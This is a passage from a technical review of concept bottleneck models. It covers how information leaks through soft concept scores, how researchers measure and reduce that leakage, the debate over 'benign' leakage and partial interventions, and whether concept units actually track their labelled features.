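The best it can do is give these groups a high, a middle and a low score. Half of all positive examples are in the middle group, and so are half of all negative ones. A random pair therefore ties with probability 1/4, and the predictor ranks every other pair correctly:

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.875$$

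A network that the researchers trained on the true signs reached this limit. Its accuracy was 75%, which is also the most that the two signs allow: it can be right about every example in which they agree and half of the rest. (The paper's appendix puts this limit at about 83%, which is a mistake.)

A jointly trained bottleneck with units for only x and y predicted the answer with an AUC of 0.999. The true signs of x and y leave an average of half a bit of uncertainty about the answer, and the model removed nearly all of it by also encoding the sign of z in those two units. The units still predicted their own concepts well, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, but each also predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75.

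An invented code shows how one unit can do both jobs. Suppose the unit for x has these outputs:

| | z positive | z negative |
|---|---|---|
| x positive | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| x negative | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The unit's rounded output is always correct for x, but anyone who knows the code can also recover the sign of z without error from the unrounded value. The unit's AUC for z is only 0.75, because a z-positive example at 0.3 ranks below a z-negative one at 0.7. The real network may have used a different code, but an AUC of 0.75 is compatible with a complete leak.

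Leakage occurred even when the bottleneck had units for all three concepts. Each unit predicted the signs of the other two numbers with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67, although the three are independent and the AUCs should have been 0.5. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that the label predictor made the sign of x appear more important than it was.

### Separate training, spare units and decorrelation

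Earlier in 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues had attributed leakage to joint training and suggested training the encoder without the task. The parity experiment did this, and leakage still occurred. A separately trained encoder is not optimized for the task, but its soft scores still reflect distances from boundaries. In sequential training, the label predictor is trained on those scores and can learn to use any information they contain.

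Another idea is to add a separate unit for the missing information. Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unlabelled unit to the model that had units for x and y, hoping that it would represent z. The x and y units still predicted the sign of z, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. The loss did not penalise storing information about z in those units, and the network could reach the same final answer wherever it stored z.

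The spare unit predicted z with an average AUC of 0.4 and a spread of 0.4 between runs. The researchers take this to mean that it didn't consistently represent z. But the average is hard to interpret because no label determines whether the unit's output rises or falls with z. An AUC of 0.1 is as informative as one of 0.9, yet the two average to 0.5, which is chance level. The leak in the named units is stronger evidence that the spare unit didn't solve the problem.

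Concept whitening, published by Chen, Bei and Rudin in 2020, decorrelates a layer's dimensions and aligns some of them with concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to the task of deciding whether a digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. They aligned two of the eight dimensions with "is a 1" and "is a 2", but gave "is a 3" no dimension of its own. Even in a run that passed the method's own purity tests, a small network could predict any of the three concepts from any single dimension with over 95% accuracy.

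One reason is that zero correlation doesn't imply independence. If A is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and B is A², the two are uncorrelated, but A determines B. The other is that each "dimension" in an image network is a whole grid of numbers, which the purity tests reduce to a single number. The small network received the full grid. In this model, the final layer received only an average of each grid, so it could not have used all the information that the small network extracted. Its weights were still misleading, at 0.874 for "is a 1" and 0.056 for "is a 2", although the two concepts matter equally for the task.

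### Measuring the leak

Calculating I(Y;Ĉ|C) requires the probability of each output given the concepts, which nobody knows for real data. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz et al., 2025) estimates I(Y;Ĉ|C) with two extra classifiers, one that predicts the output from the true concepts and one that predicts it from the true and predicted concepts together. Each classifier's average value of −log₂ p on new examples, where p is the probability it gave to the correct output, estimates the entropy of the output given that classifier's inputs. Subtracting the second estimate from the first gives the estimated leakage in bits.

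The estimate is too low if the second classifier fails to find a pattern in the soft scores, and too high if the first makes poor use of the true concepts. Makonnen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which they could vary how much extra information entered the predicted concepts. As they reduced that information, the estimates fell in nearly every setting, most reliably with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Some estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be. The researchers checked that the estimates moved in the right direction, which is weaker than checking that they gave the right number of bits.

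Ragkousis and Parbhoo look for the examples that leakage affects. They build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, from the true concept values, then test whether the soft scores can split any of the tree's final groups further. In the reptile example, lizards and newts end up in one group of 60, with one bit of uncertainty about which is which. The question "is the 'lays eggs' score above 0.9?" separates them perfectly, so the leakage is one bit in that group and 0.6 bits averaged over all 100 photographs. There is no leakage in the group of dogs. A doctor could use such a tree to see which patients' predictions depend on the exact values of the soft scores.

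### Scores for each concept

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage one unit at a time. Their concept-task score is the extra share of the uncertainty about the output that a predicted concept removes, compared with the true one:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{I(\hat C_i;Y) - I(C_i;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

Their interconcept score does the same for pairs of concepts:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = N(\hat C_i, \hat C_j) - N(C_i, C_j), \qquad N(A,B) = \frac{I(A;B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}$$

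Parisini and colleagues replace negative results with zero, and a model's overall scores are the averages over its concepts and pairs.

These scores can detect leaks that the first formula misses. Suppose a patient needs an operation if either of two findings is present, and each finding is an independent coin flip. The output then has 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the true first finding removes 0.31 bits, or 38%. If the unit for the first finding also encodes the second in its decimals, it removes 100%, and its concept-task score is 0.62. But I(Y;Ĉ|C) is zero, because the two true findings already determine the output. The leak still matters in practice, because a doctor who corrects the first finding may erase information about the second that the label predictor used.

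The unit-by-unit approach can miss leakage too. Two units could each reveal nothing extra alone but reveal a missing concept in combination. A unit can also score zero when the information it gains from elsewhere cancels out the information it loses about its own concept.

Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that scored almost the same on standard measures. They replaced every predicted concept with its true value, then measured how far each model's accuracy fell below that of a label predictor trained on true concepts. The last column below shows this gap.

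| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-variable task | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Three-variable task | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 points |
| Computer-drawn 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Computer-drawn 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67 points |

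The second model in each pair relied heavily on information that was lost when true concept values replaced the predicted ones. The new scores identified the leakier model in every pair, while concept accuracy did not reveal the leakage.

The researchers then trained many models on each dataset and calculated the correlation between each score and the shortfall, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. They included an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, which uses small networks to predict each concept from the units for the other concepts.

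| Data | Concept-task score | Interconcept score | Older score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-variable task | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 3D shapes | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The concept-task score did better than the older measure on the two sets of real photographs. Judging by the squared correlation, it accounts for about half of the variation for birds and about a quarter for skin lesions. But the models also differed in λ, the weight on the concept loss, and a low λ tends to increase both leakage and the shortfall. The correlations therefore don't show how much the scores would add for a developer who already knows λ.

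Raising λ reduced leakage but did not eliminate it, and models that passed on logits retained more leakage than models that passed on probabilities. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Limiting the label predictor to weighted sums increased it in 7 of 9 when the task was not a weighted sum of the concepts.

Concept embeddings, which give the label predictor a vector for each concept, leaked information at every setting. Their task accuracy rose with the amount of information about the output in the vectors and was unrelated to concept accuracy. Parisini and colleagues also found what they call alignment leakage in the three-variable and bird data, but not in three other datasets. These models have two vectors for each concept, and training often switches them to the correct one, so the network can learn to put more information about the output into that vector. Editing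 a concept then improves the answer partly by selecting the vector with more of this information, so the improvement is weak evidence that the model uses the concept's meaning.

### Low scores and unused leaks

Skirzyński and colleagues calculated both scores for four designs trained on the robot pictures, using the twelve-concept set in which six familiar feet replace "pointy". Each result comes from a single training run.

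| Design | Concept-task score | Interconcept score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The probabilistic bottleneck, which represents each concept as a normal distribution, had the highest leakage scores. The energy-based model appears almost free of leakage, but only because, until someone edits a concept, it predicts the robot's type directly from an encoding of the picture without using its concepts. The concept units therefore don't need to carry extra information. A low leakage score is reassuring only if the output depends on the concepts.

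A high score can mislead in the other direction, because a label predictor may not use the extra information in the units. Skirzyński and colleagues tested whether each model used it by rounding the model's own concept predictions to yes or no and entering them as if an expert had supplied them. This leaves every concept's yes-or-no value unchanged, so accuracy should stay the same if the model uses only those values. Accuracy changed by 0.0 points for the standard bottleneck in the table, which suggests that its modest leakage had no effect on its predictions. For concept embeddings, accuracy fell by 18 points on the robots whose concepts the researchers edited.

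Models trained on automatic labels also failed this test. Accuracy on the edited robots fell by 5 to 11 points in label-free bottlenecks, which are designed for such labels. Entering the true answers lowered accuracy by 5 to 15 points. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models rely on leakage. Some of the loss may instead occur because the test replaces each ordinary score with an unusually high or low one, which the label predictor may handle badly.

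### Shuffled labels

In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) used a test that avoids the problem of extreme values. Park shuffled the concept labels among a set of training images, so that each image received another image's complete set. The labels kept their frequencies and combinations but no longer had any connection with the images. Park then retrained each model with the shuffled labels and the correct final answers. As in the parity experiment, a model that depends on what its concepts mean should do no better than chance.

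The images came from CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs of 100 kinds of object, so random guessing would be 1% accurate. A language model wrote the 892 concepts, and CLIP supplied the labels.

| Model | Accuracy after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | 1.0% |
| Park's latent-class model | 1.0% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 5.0% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 65.3% |

Park's own design passes on hard values and models which concepts tend to occur together. The stochastic bottleneck also models how concepts vary together, but it uses jointly normal scores and leaked slightly. The label-free bottleneck was about as accurate with shuffled labels (65.3%) as with the original ones (64.8%). Identifying one of 100 equally common objects takes about 6.6 bits, and 65.3% accuracy requires at least 3.4 bits, all of which are leakage when the labels are shuffled.

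The random boundaries in the digit experiment suggest why. A label-free bottleneck computes hundreds of real-valued scores from the output of a trained image network. Together, these scores can preserve most of the information the network extracted from the image, whatever the scores are named, so the label predictor can learn to recognise objects from them.

In the original model, where the labels are right, a "has wheels" score may well track wheels. But the model's accuracy is no evidence that it does, because the model is just as accurate when the names are wrong. Park also had to switch off a filter that normally discards concepts the model can't predict, since it would have removed every shuffled concept. In ordinary use, that filter would have caught names as wrong as these.

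## Whether leakage should be removed

The usual case for removing leakage is that it spoils corrections, misleads people who read the concept scores, and hides shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the worry about shortcuts but disputes the rest, and argues that a model with an incomplete concept list needs some leakage to be useful.

### The case for removal

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. The encoder could score fur slightly above tail for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the label predictor could use this order to tell the animals apart. If a person then sees fur on a dog and correctly sets the fur score to 1, that score will be higher than the tail score, and the model may classify the dog as a cat.

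Leakage misleads a reader, who can't tell whether a high "fur" score reflects fur or the model's prediction that the animal is a cat. In one of Havasi and colleagues' experiments, a jointly trained model with a low weight on the concept loss identified 82.1% of birds but got all 112 attributes right for only 0.1% of them. This measure is strict, since a single wrong attribute counts as a failure, but a similar model with a higher weight got all 112 right for 47.7% of birds.

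A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. Suppose a hospital sends patients with the worst knees to one particular X-ray machine. A "bone spur" score could then partly reflect which machine was used, but a doctor would see only a plausible number. The model might fail at another hospital, or treat some groups of patients unfairly, without any sign of a problem in its concept scores.

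### Hard values

The simplest remedy is to train the label predictor on the true yes-or-no labels and give it only yes-or-no values when the model is in use. Havasi and colleagues draw 200 lists of yes-or-no values from the encoder's probabilities for each input and average the label predictor's answers. If "lays eggs" has a probability of 0.95 for a lizard and 0.85 for a newt, most of the lists contain "yes" for both. For each "yes", the label predictor gives lizard and newt equal probability because its training data did not distinguish them, so drawing more lists does not break the tie.

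The researchers compared this model with soft ones on the bird photographs and on the hospital records of 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15. Severe low blood pressure adds 3 points to the score, and a mild fever adds 1. The task's 22 concepts are findings of this kind, so its concept list is complete, as is the list for the birds.

| Model | Birds, all concepts right | Birds, species right | Patients, all concepts right | Patients, score right |
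|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, concepts in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The hard model was 3.2 points less accurate than the soft joint model on the birds and 1.4 points less accurate on the patients. Havasi and colleagues attribute the soft models' poorer concept predictions to leakage. But the encoder of the soft independent model also learns from the concept labels alone, so leakage can't explain why the hard model's concept accuracy was 20 points higher on the birds. The hard model trained for 150 passes through the photographs and the soft models for 60, which may explain much of the gap. On the patient data, both kinds of model trained for 20 passes and had the same concept accuracy. With equal training, the hard model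 might trail the soft joint model by more than 3.2 points on the birds.

Rounding also discards information about how sure the encoder is. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a small dataset in which the concept is clear for one class and impossible to determine for the other, so uncertainty about the concept reveals the class. A model with hard values was 51.9% accurate. Running the encoder repeatedly with random units switched off, then averaging the rounded outputs, raised accuracy to 95.2%. When the task was to tell odd digits from even ones using uninformative concepts, the same method stayed at chance, while soft scores reached 67.3%.

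Lockhart and colleagues describe their averaged values as free of leakage, but nearly all of the improvement to 95.2% is leakage under the formula I(Y;Ĉ|C), because the true concept carries no information about the class in that dataset. The formula therefore counts as leakage some information a doctor would want, such as a sign that the scan is too blurred to show whether there is a spur.

Hard values don't rule out leakage either, since a long list of irrelevant yes-or-no concepts can still predict the output. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) removes the trained label predictor. GPT-4 lists the concepts that belong to each class, and a class's score is the sum of its concepts' scores. The final step therefore can't learn to decode extra information from the concept scores. But the training labels for each picture include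 only concepts from its correct class, so the encoder may learn to raise the scores of all the goldfish concepts whenever it recognises a goldfish.

### Concepts in sequence, with a side channel

An encoder that predicts each concept separately can produce impossible combinations. If an animal has either fur or scales and each has a probability of 0.5, separate draws give it both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter. Havasi and colleagues instead predict the concepts one after another, using the input and the concepts already drawn:

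$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_k p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

Once the model has drawn "fur", it can give "scales" a probability of zero. If a person enters "scales" by hand, the model weights each draw by the probability it gave "scales" based on the earlier concepts in that draw. Draws with "fur" get a weight of 0 and draws without it get a weight of 1, so correcting the later concept also corrects the earlier one. In the table above, this model comes within one point of the soft joint model on birds and slightly exceeds it on patients.

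Better predictions don't help when the list itself is incomplete, so the researchers add a side channel of unlabelled yes-or-no units, 20 for patients and 100 for birds. They also train a small network to guess those units from the named concepts alone. A user can switch the side channel off by giving the label predictor these guesses instead of the real values. Comparing the two modes yields an estimate of how complete the concept list is:

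$$\text{completeness} = \frac{I(Y;C)}{I(Y;C,X)}$$

For the 100 photographs of dogs, lizards and newts, the named concepts supply 0.97 of the 1.57 bits needed to identify the animal, so the score is 0.62.

When the researchers withheld some of the concepts, the model with a side channel was about as accurate as a soft joint model. With the side channel off, it was about as accurate as a hard model without one. They conclude that the side channel captures what the soft model would have leaked. Their remedy therefore keeps the extra information, but in a channel that people know about and can turn off. It also needs more computation. By their approximate timings, training took about 19 times as long as for a soft model on the patient data and five to six times as long on the bird data.

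A model may still use its side channel more than it needs to. Debot and Marra add a training penalty for predictions that change when the side channel's content is replaced. On celebrity photographs, the most accurate model with a weighted-sum label predictor scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty shifted much of the weight from unlabelled units to concepts such as "gray hair".

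### A penalty on extra information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025) trace leakage to the concept loss, which rewards a unit for containing its concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else. A unit could in principle encode the whole input and still satisfy the loss. They therefore add a penalty on I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information about the input that unit j contains beyond its concept's true value.

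To make this computable, they treat each unit's output as a bell curve with mean fⱼ(x) and variance 1, and give each yes-or-no concept a fixed target t, which is +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". Written so that lower is better, the full loss is

$$L = L_Y + \beta \sum_j L_{C,j} + \gamma \sum_j D_{KL}\big(\mathcal N(f_j(x),1)\,\|\,\mathcal N(t(c_j),1)\big)$$

Here β and γ are weights, and D_KL measures how far apart two distributions are. For two normal distributions with variance 1, it equals half the squared distance between their means, so each unit's penalty is ½(fⱼ(x) − t(cⱼ))².

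In the reptile example, the "lays eggs" probabilities are 0.95 for the lizard and 0.85 for the newt. These correspond to logits of about 2.94 and 1.73, with penalties of 0.002 and 0.80. Moving both logits to 3 removes the penalty and the difference that identified the newt. The random noise in each unit obscures any small difference that remains. A person who edits a concept can enter +3 or −3, which avoids the makeshift percentiles in Koh and colleagues' models.

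To measure the effect, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of each picture out of the concept list. They then estimated how much of the uncertainty about those properties the units removed, beyond what the true concepts remove.

| Data | Leaked, no penalty | Leaked, strong penalty | Task accuracy, no penalty | Task accuracy, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D objects | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
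| 3D shapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two rows the task was to name an object's shape, and the concepts contained little information about shape. The unpenalised model's near-perfect accuracy came mostly from information outside its concepts, and accuracy fell when the strong penalty removed that information. The researchers argue that such a loss is not bad, because predictions then depend less on extra information. That is fair for these pictures, but on CIFAR-10 the penalty lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and left nearly all of the measured leakage in place. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage remains difficult to remove completely on varied data.

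A low leakage score can also be misleading. With a weak penalty on the 3D shapes, the score fell to 2.5%, but the model still identified every shape. A medium penalty reduced the score to 0.2%, and accuracy dropped to 32.2%. The score tracks the colours of the floor and walls, so the units in the weakly penalised model may have encoded the shape directly.

Correcting concepts helped most with weak and medium penalties. Without a penalty, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error. On the animal data, where little information had leaked, the penalty barely changed how much corrections helped.

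Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report that removing leakage need not reduce accuracy. They penalise the total information the concept units hold about the input, while rewarding information about the output. On birds, a soft joint model's accuracy rose from 70.8% to about 72.7%, and one leakage score fell from 4.69 to about 2.0. On animals, the penalty raised accuracy for some designs and lowered it for others.

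These results are consistent with the losses in the table above, because the bird list in the accuracy test was complete, so a model could do well without leaking. The penalty also may not have worked as intended. When Galliamov and colleagues estimated the information in their models during training, the ordinary bottlenecks compressed the input more than the penalised ones. The gains may instead have come from retaining more useful information about the output.

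### The argument for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga starts from the premise that most concept lists are incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts can't match an ordinary network's accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people preferred accuracy to interpretability, and concludes that a practical model must let in information from outside the list. That conclusion depends on what the model is for, because someone who needs to know everything that influenced a decision may prefer the less accurate model.

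Part of the disagreement is over the definition of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga counts a side channel as a form of leakage, while Havasi and colleagues propose one as a remedy. Both let information outside the named concepts reach the output but want it kept separate from the concept values that people edit.

Leakage is benign, on Espinosa Zarlenga's account, if each concept's representation Ĉᵢ splits into a part C̄ᵢ that an edit changes and a residual Rᵢ that it leaves alone, and two conditions hold. Sufficiency requires the residuals together to supply whatever the concept list lacks:

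$$I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C)$$

Localization requires the editable part to contribute as much to the prediction as the true concept would:

$$I(Y;\bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

The subscript −i means every concept except i. For the 100 photographs of dogs, lizards and newts, suppose the "lays eggs" unit is always right and the model has a single residual. Sufficiency then requires the residual to add 0.6 bits, and localization requires "lays eggs" to add 0.97 bits when the residual is already known.

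| Content of the residual | Bits added by the residual | Bits added by "lays eggs" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.97 |
| The name of the animal | 0.6 | 0 |
| Whether the animal has scales | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| Lizard or newt, with a coin flip for dogs | 0.6 | 0.97 |

A residual that identifies the animal makes the concept redundant, so editing "lays eggs" need not change the answer. Only the last residual meets both conditions exactly. "Has scales" is the obvious missing concept, but it doesn't fully meet them because the animals with scales in this set also lay eggs. Missing concepts are often correlated with named ones, so even a sensible residual may only partly satisfy localization.

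To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. The training program replaces every concept with its true value, leaves the residual as it is, and calculates the task loss again:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb E\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big]$$

For a lizard, the program enters the true values of "lays eggs" and "has four legs". The loss can be low only if the residual distinguishes lizards from newts. If the label predictor is flexible enough and edits leave the residual alone, the lowest possible value of this loss is

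$$H(Y \mid C,R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y;R \mid C)$$

Training can't change H(Y|C), so it lowers the loss by increasing I(Y;R|C), which is what sufficiency requires.

There is no such proof for localization. Espinosa Zarlenga expects it because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the value that someone enters is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere. In one experiment that supports this, the training program overwrote 22 units of an ordinary network with true bird attributes and used no concept loss. The network learned to respond to edits, and the units' own values were higher for a bird with the attribute than for one without it about 81% of the time.

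### Twenty-two attributes and 500 unlabelled units

In the main test, the incomplete bird task, adding 500 unlabelled units to the 22 attributes raised accuracy from 47.6% to 73.3% with almost no change in the concept scores. The leaky model used the new training term, while the baseline was an independent bottleneck with only the attributes.

Correcting attributes also helped the leaky model. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent bottleneck with all 22 attributes corrected. Leakage therefore doesn't necessarily spoil interventions, though it can. Several leaky designs trained without the new term stopped improving with corrections on this task, although the same designs did improve when they had all 112 attributes.

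Both models compute a species' score as a weighted sum, so Espinosa Zarlenga then compared how they used the attributes by listing the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45, and a leaky model trained without the new term shared 2.01 with the independent bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why people should regard the independent bottleneck as interpretable but not the leaky model.

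The five largest weights can still be a small part of the total. Suppose five attributes each have a weight of 2 and 500 unlabelled units each have a weight of 0.1. If every unit has a value of 1, the attributes add 10 to the score and the unlabelled units add 50. The test shows that the leaky model uses the attributes in a familiar way, but not how often they decide the answer. The 26-point difference in accuracy suggests that the other units often decide it.

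The nearly equal concept scores are not surprising either, because the concept loss trains the 22 named units directly and the model has 500 other places to store extra information. Accurate attributes are valuable to a reader, but they don't establish what the prediction depends on. A good response to corrections doesn't establish this either. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well and still encode a lot of task information in its side channel. Their score for reliance on the side channel would be more informative, but Espinosa Zarlenga does not report it.

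Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that with an incomplete concept list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This conflates explaining why the model chose a species with explaining why the bird belongs to a species. Anyone with the independent bottleneck's 22 scores and its weights can recalculate its answer exactly, even when it is wrong. The scores fully explain the model's choice, but not why a misclassified bird belongs to a different species. The leaky model's scores don't fully explain either the model's choice or the bird's actual species.

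Shortcuts are the least resolved part of the dispute. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the concern legitimate but sets it aside because all neural networks can learn shortcuts. They can, but a strict bottleneck can offer some protection that an ordinary network lacks, as it did when Koh and colleagues shuffled the backgrounds in their bird images. Five hundred unlabelled units could let background information bypass the attributes, and the measures in the 22-attribute test might not reveal it.

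### Correcting some concepts but not others

The new training term covers only the case where someone corrects every concept, but a doctor may have time to check only two or three. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that correcting a concept can increase the task loss by any amount, even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency is arbitrarily close to exact.

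Correcting a concept leaves the residual unchanged, which can produce a combination of the two that rarely or never occurred in the label predictor's training. The two conditions limit what information the representation contains, but they don't determine how the label predictor responds to such a combination. Espinosa Zarlenga had already said that benign leakage alone can't guarantee useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on the label predictor.

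Verghese and colleagues tested the problem with 80 sets of 50 bird attributes, correcting each set in 512 random orders. Models trained with L_int improved on average once every attribute was correct. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss at some point rose above its level with no corrections. The increase was small, with an average maximum of 0.0054, although the effects on individual birds could be larger than the average over all birds.

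They reduced the problem with another penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb E\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S\cup\{i\}} - \ell_S)\big]$$

ℓ_S is the task loss after correcting the set of concepts S, and i is the next concept. If correcting "wing colour" raises the loss from 0.50 to 0.53, the penalty is 0.03, and if the loss falls, the penalty is zero. Adding this term to L_int lowered the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average maximum increase to 0.0004, while species accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 78.1%. So a model with a side channel can be accurate and have mostly harmless corrections, but it has to be trained for both.

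### What the model is for

If people mainly want accurate answers and the chance to correct them, Espinosa Zarlenga's position is stronger. A doctor who makes the final decision herself gains little from a model that gets half of its cases wrong because it lacks a few concepts. Partial reasons and useful corrections are better than what an ordinary network offers, as long as nobody presents the named findings as the whole basis for the answer.

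The case for removing leakage is stronger when someone must show what did not affect a decision. If a hospital must show that its model ignores which machine took the X-ray, correct "bone spur" scores and sensible weights are not enough while 500 other units also feed the output. The hospital needs a short list of hard concepts, a label predictor trained on their true values, and a check that the encoder's mistakes don't depend on the machine. It gives up some accuracy for that assurance, and a large loss is also a sign that the list is missing something important.

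An explicit side channel suits developers who haven't yet settled on a list of concepts, because they can switch the channel off and see which answers change. Almudévar and colleagues suggest combining a side channel with their penalty, to keep the extra information in the channel and out of the named units. Neither side's argument supports leaving that information mixed into the named scores, where correcting a score can destroy it and developers can't switch it off separately.

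## Whether a concept unit means what its label says

A "bone spur" unit can be free of leakage and still respond to something other than bone spurs. When people say that it represents spurs, they may mean that it predicts radiologists' labels on X-rays like those in the training data, that it responds to the part of the X-ray where a spur would appear, or that it keeps tracking spurs when other features of the X-rays change. Concept accuracy usually tests only the first. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard called alignment. A concept fails this standard if someone could find or construct an input from which the model and a person would infer different concepts.

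### Two findings that always occur together

Suppose half the knees in a training set have both a bone spur and a narrowed joint space, and the other half have neither. The table lists four things the "bone spur" unit could learn to detect, with its output for each kind of knee.

| What the unit detects | Both findings | Neither | Spur only | Narrowing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spur | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
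| Narrowing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four units match every label in the training data and would match every label in test data from the same source, so a hospital couldn't tell from 100% concept accuracy which unit it has. Koh and colleagues warn in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still have high concept accuracy on skewed validation data. The hospital could distinguish all four units by testing them on knees with only one of the findings.

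A unit can also respond to the right part of the image but fail under new conditions, for instance if it detects spurs only at one X-ray machine's contrast. Conversely, a unit that predicts spurs from narrowing may stay accurate at every hospital if the two findings nearly always develop together.

The overlap doesn't have to be perfect. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, consider an encoder that already predicts some concepts perfectly. Suppose that s of these each provide a clue to another concept. Each clue is present in at least a fraction β of images, and when present it gives the other concept's value with an error rate of at most α. Then some rule can predict that concept from the clues alone, with an error rate of

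$$\epsilon \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

If the clues occur independently, the last term is the chance that no clue is present. With ten clues, each present in 30% of images and wrong 5% of the time, the bound is about 0.08. A "red fruit" unit could be correct on about 92% of images without using the colour of any fruit. The theorem shows that such a rule exists but doesn't show that training will find it.

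### Where the units respond

A saliency map colours each pixel of an input according to its effect on a chosen output. The simplest kind uses the slope of the output with respect to each pixel's brightness. But the slope can be close to zero at an important pixel if the unit's output is already near its maximum. A method called integrated gradients therefore averages the slope over a series of images between a baseline x′, such as a black picture, and the real picture x:

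$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_j\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Here g_j is the output for concept j and i is a pixel. The sum of these values over all pixels equals the unit's output for the picture minus its output for the baseline.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made such maps for bird classifiers, using pictures for which the models had predicted the concept correctly. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird in both a joint and an independent bottleneck. The maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three saliency methods they tried. They concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image, but suspected that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. They published maps for only a few concepts and did not measure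 how far the maps were from the right parts of the bird.

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) measured how far the pixel most relevant to a concept unit was from the labelled position of the corresponding bird part. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a unit's output among the units that fed into it, layer by layer, back to the pixels. In images of 299 by 299 pixels, the average distance was about 100 pixels. Two random points in a square of that size are about 156 pixels apart on average, so the method did better than chance, but any point on the bird would probably do so too. With integrated gradients, the distances were about a third larger for most parts. The concept predictions were 96.9% accurate.

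Furby and colleagues suspected that the labels were the problem, because they give every bird of a species the same attributes even when the birds look quite different, as male and female mallards do.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues tested this explanation in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024). Each new image showed three playing cards, every label was correct, and the task was to name the poker hand. When the cards appeared in many combinations, most units had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance on the right card, compared with 33% if it were spread evenly.

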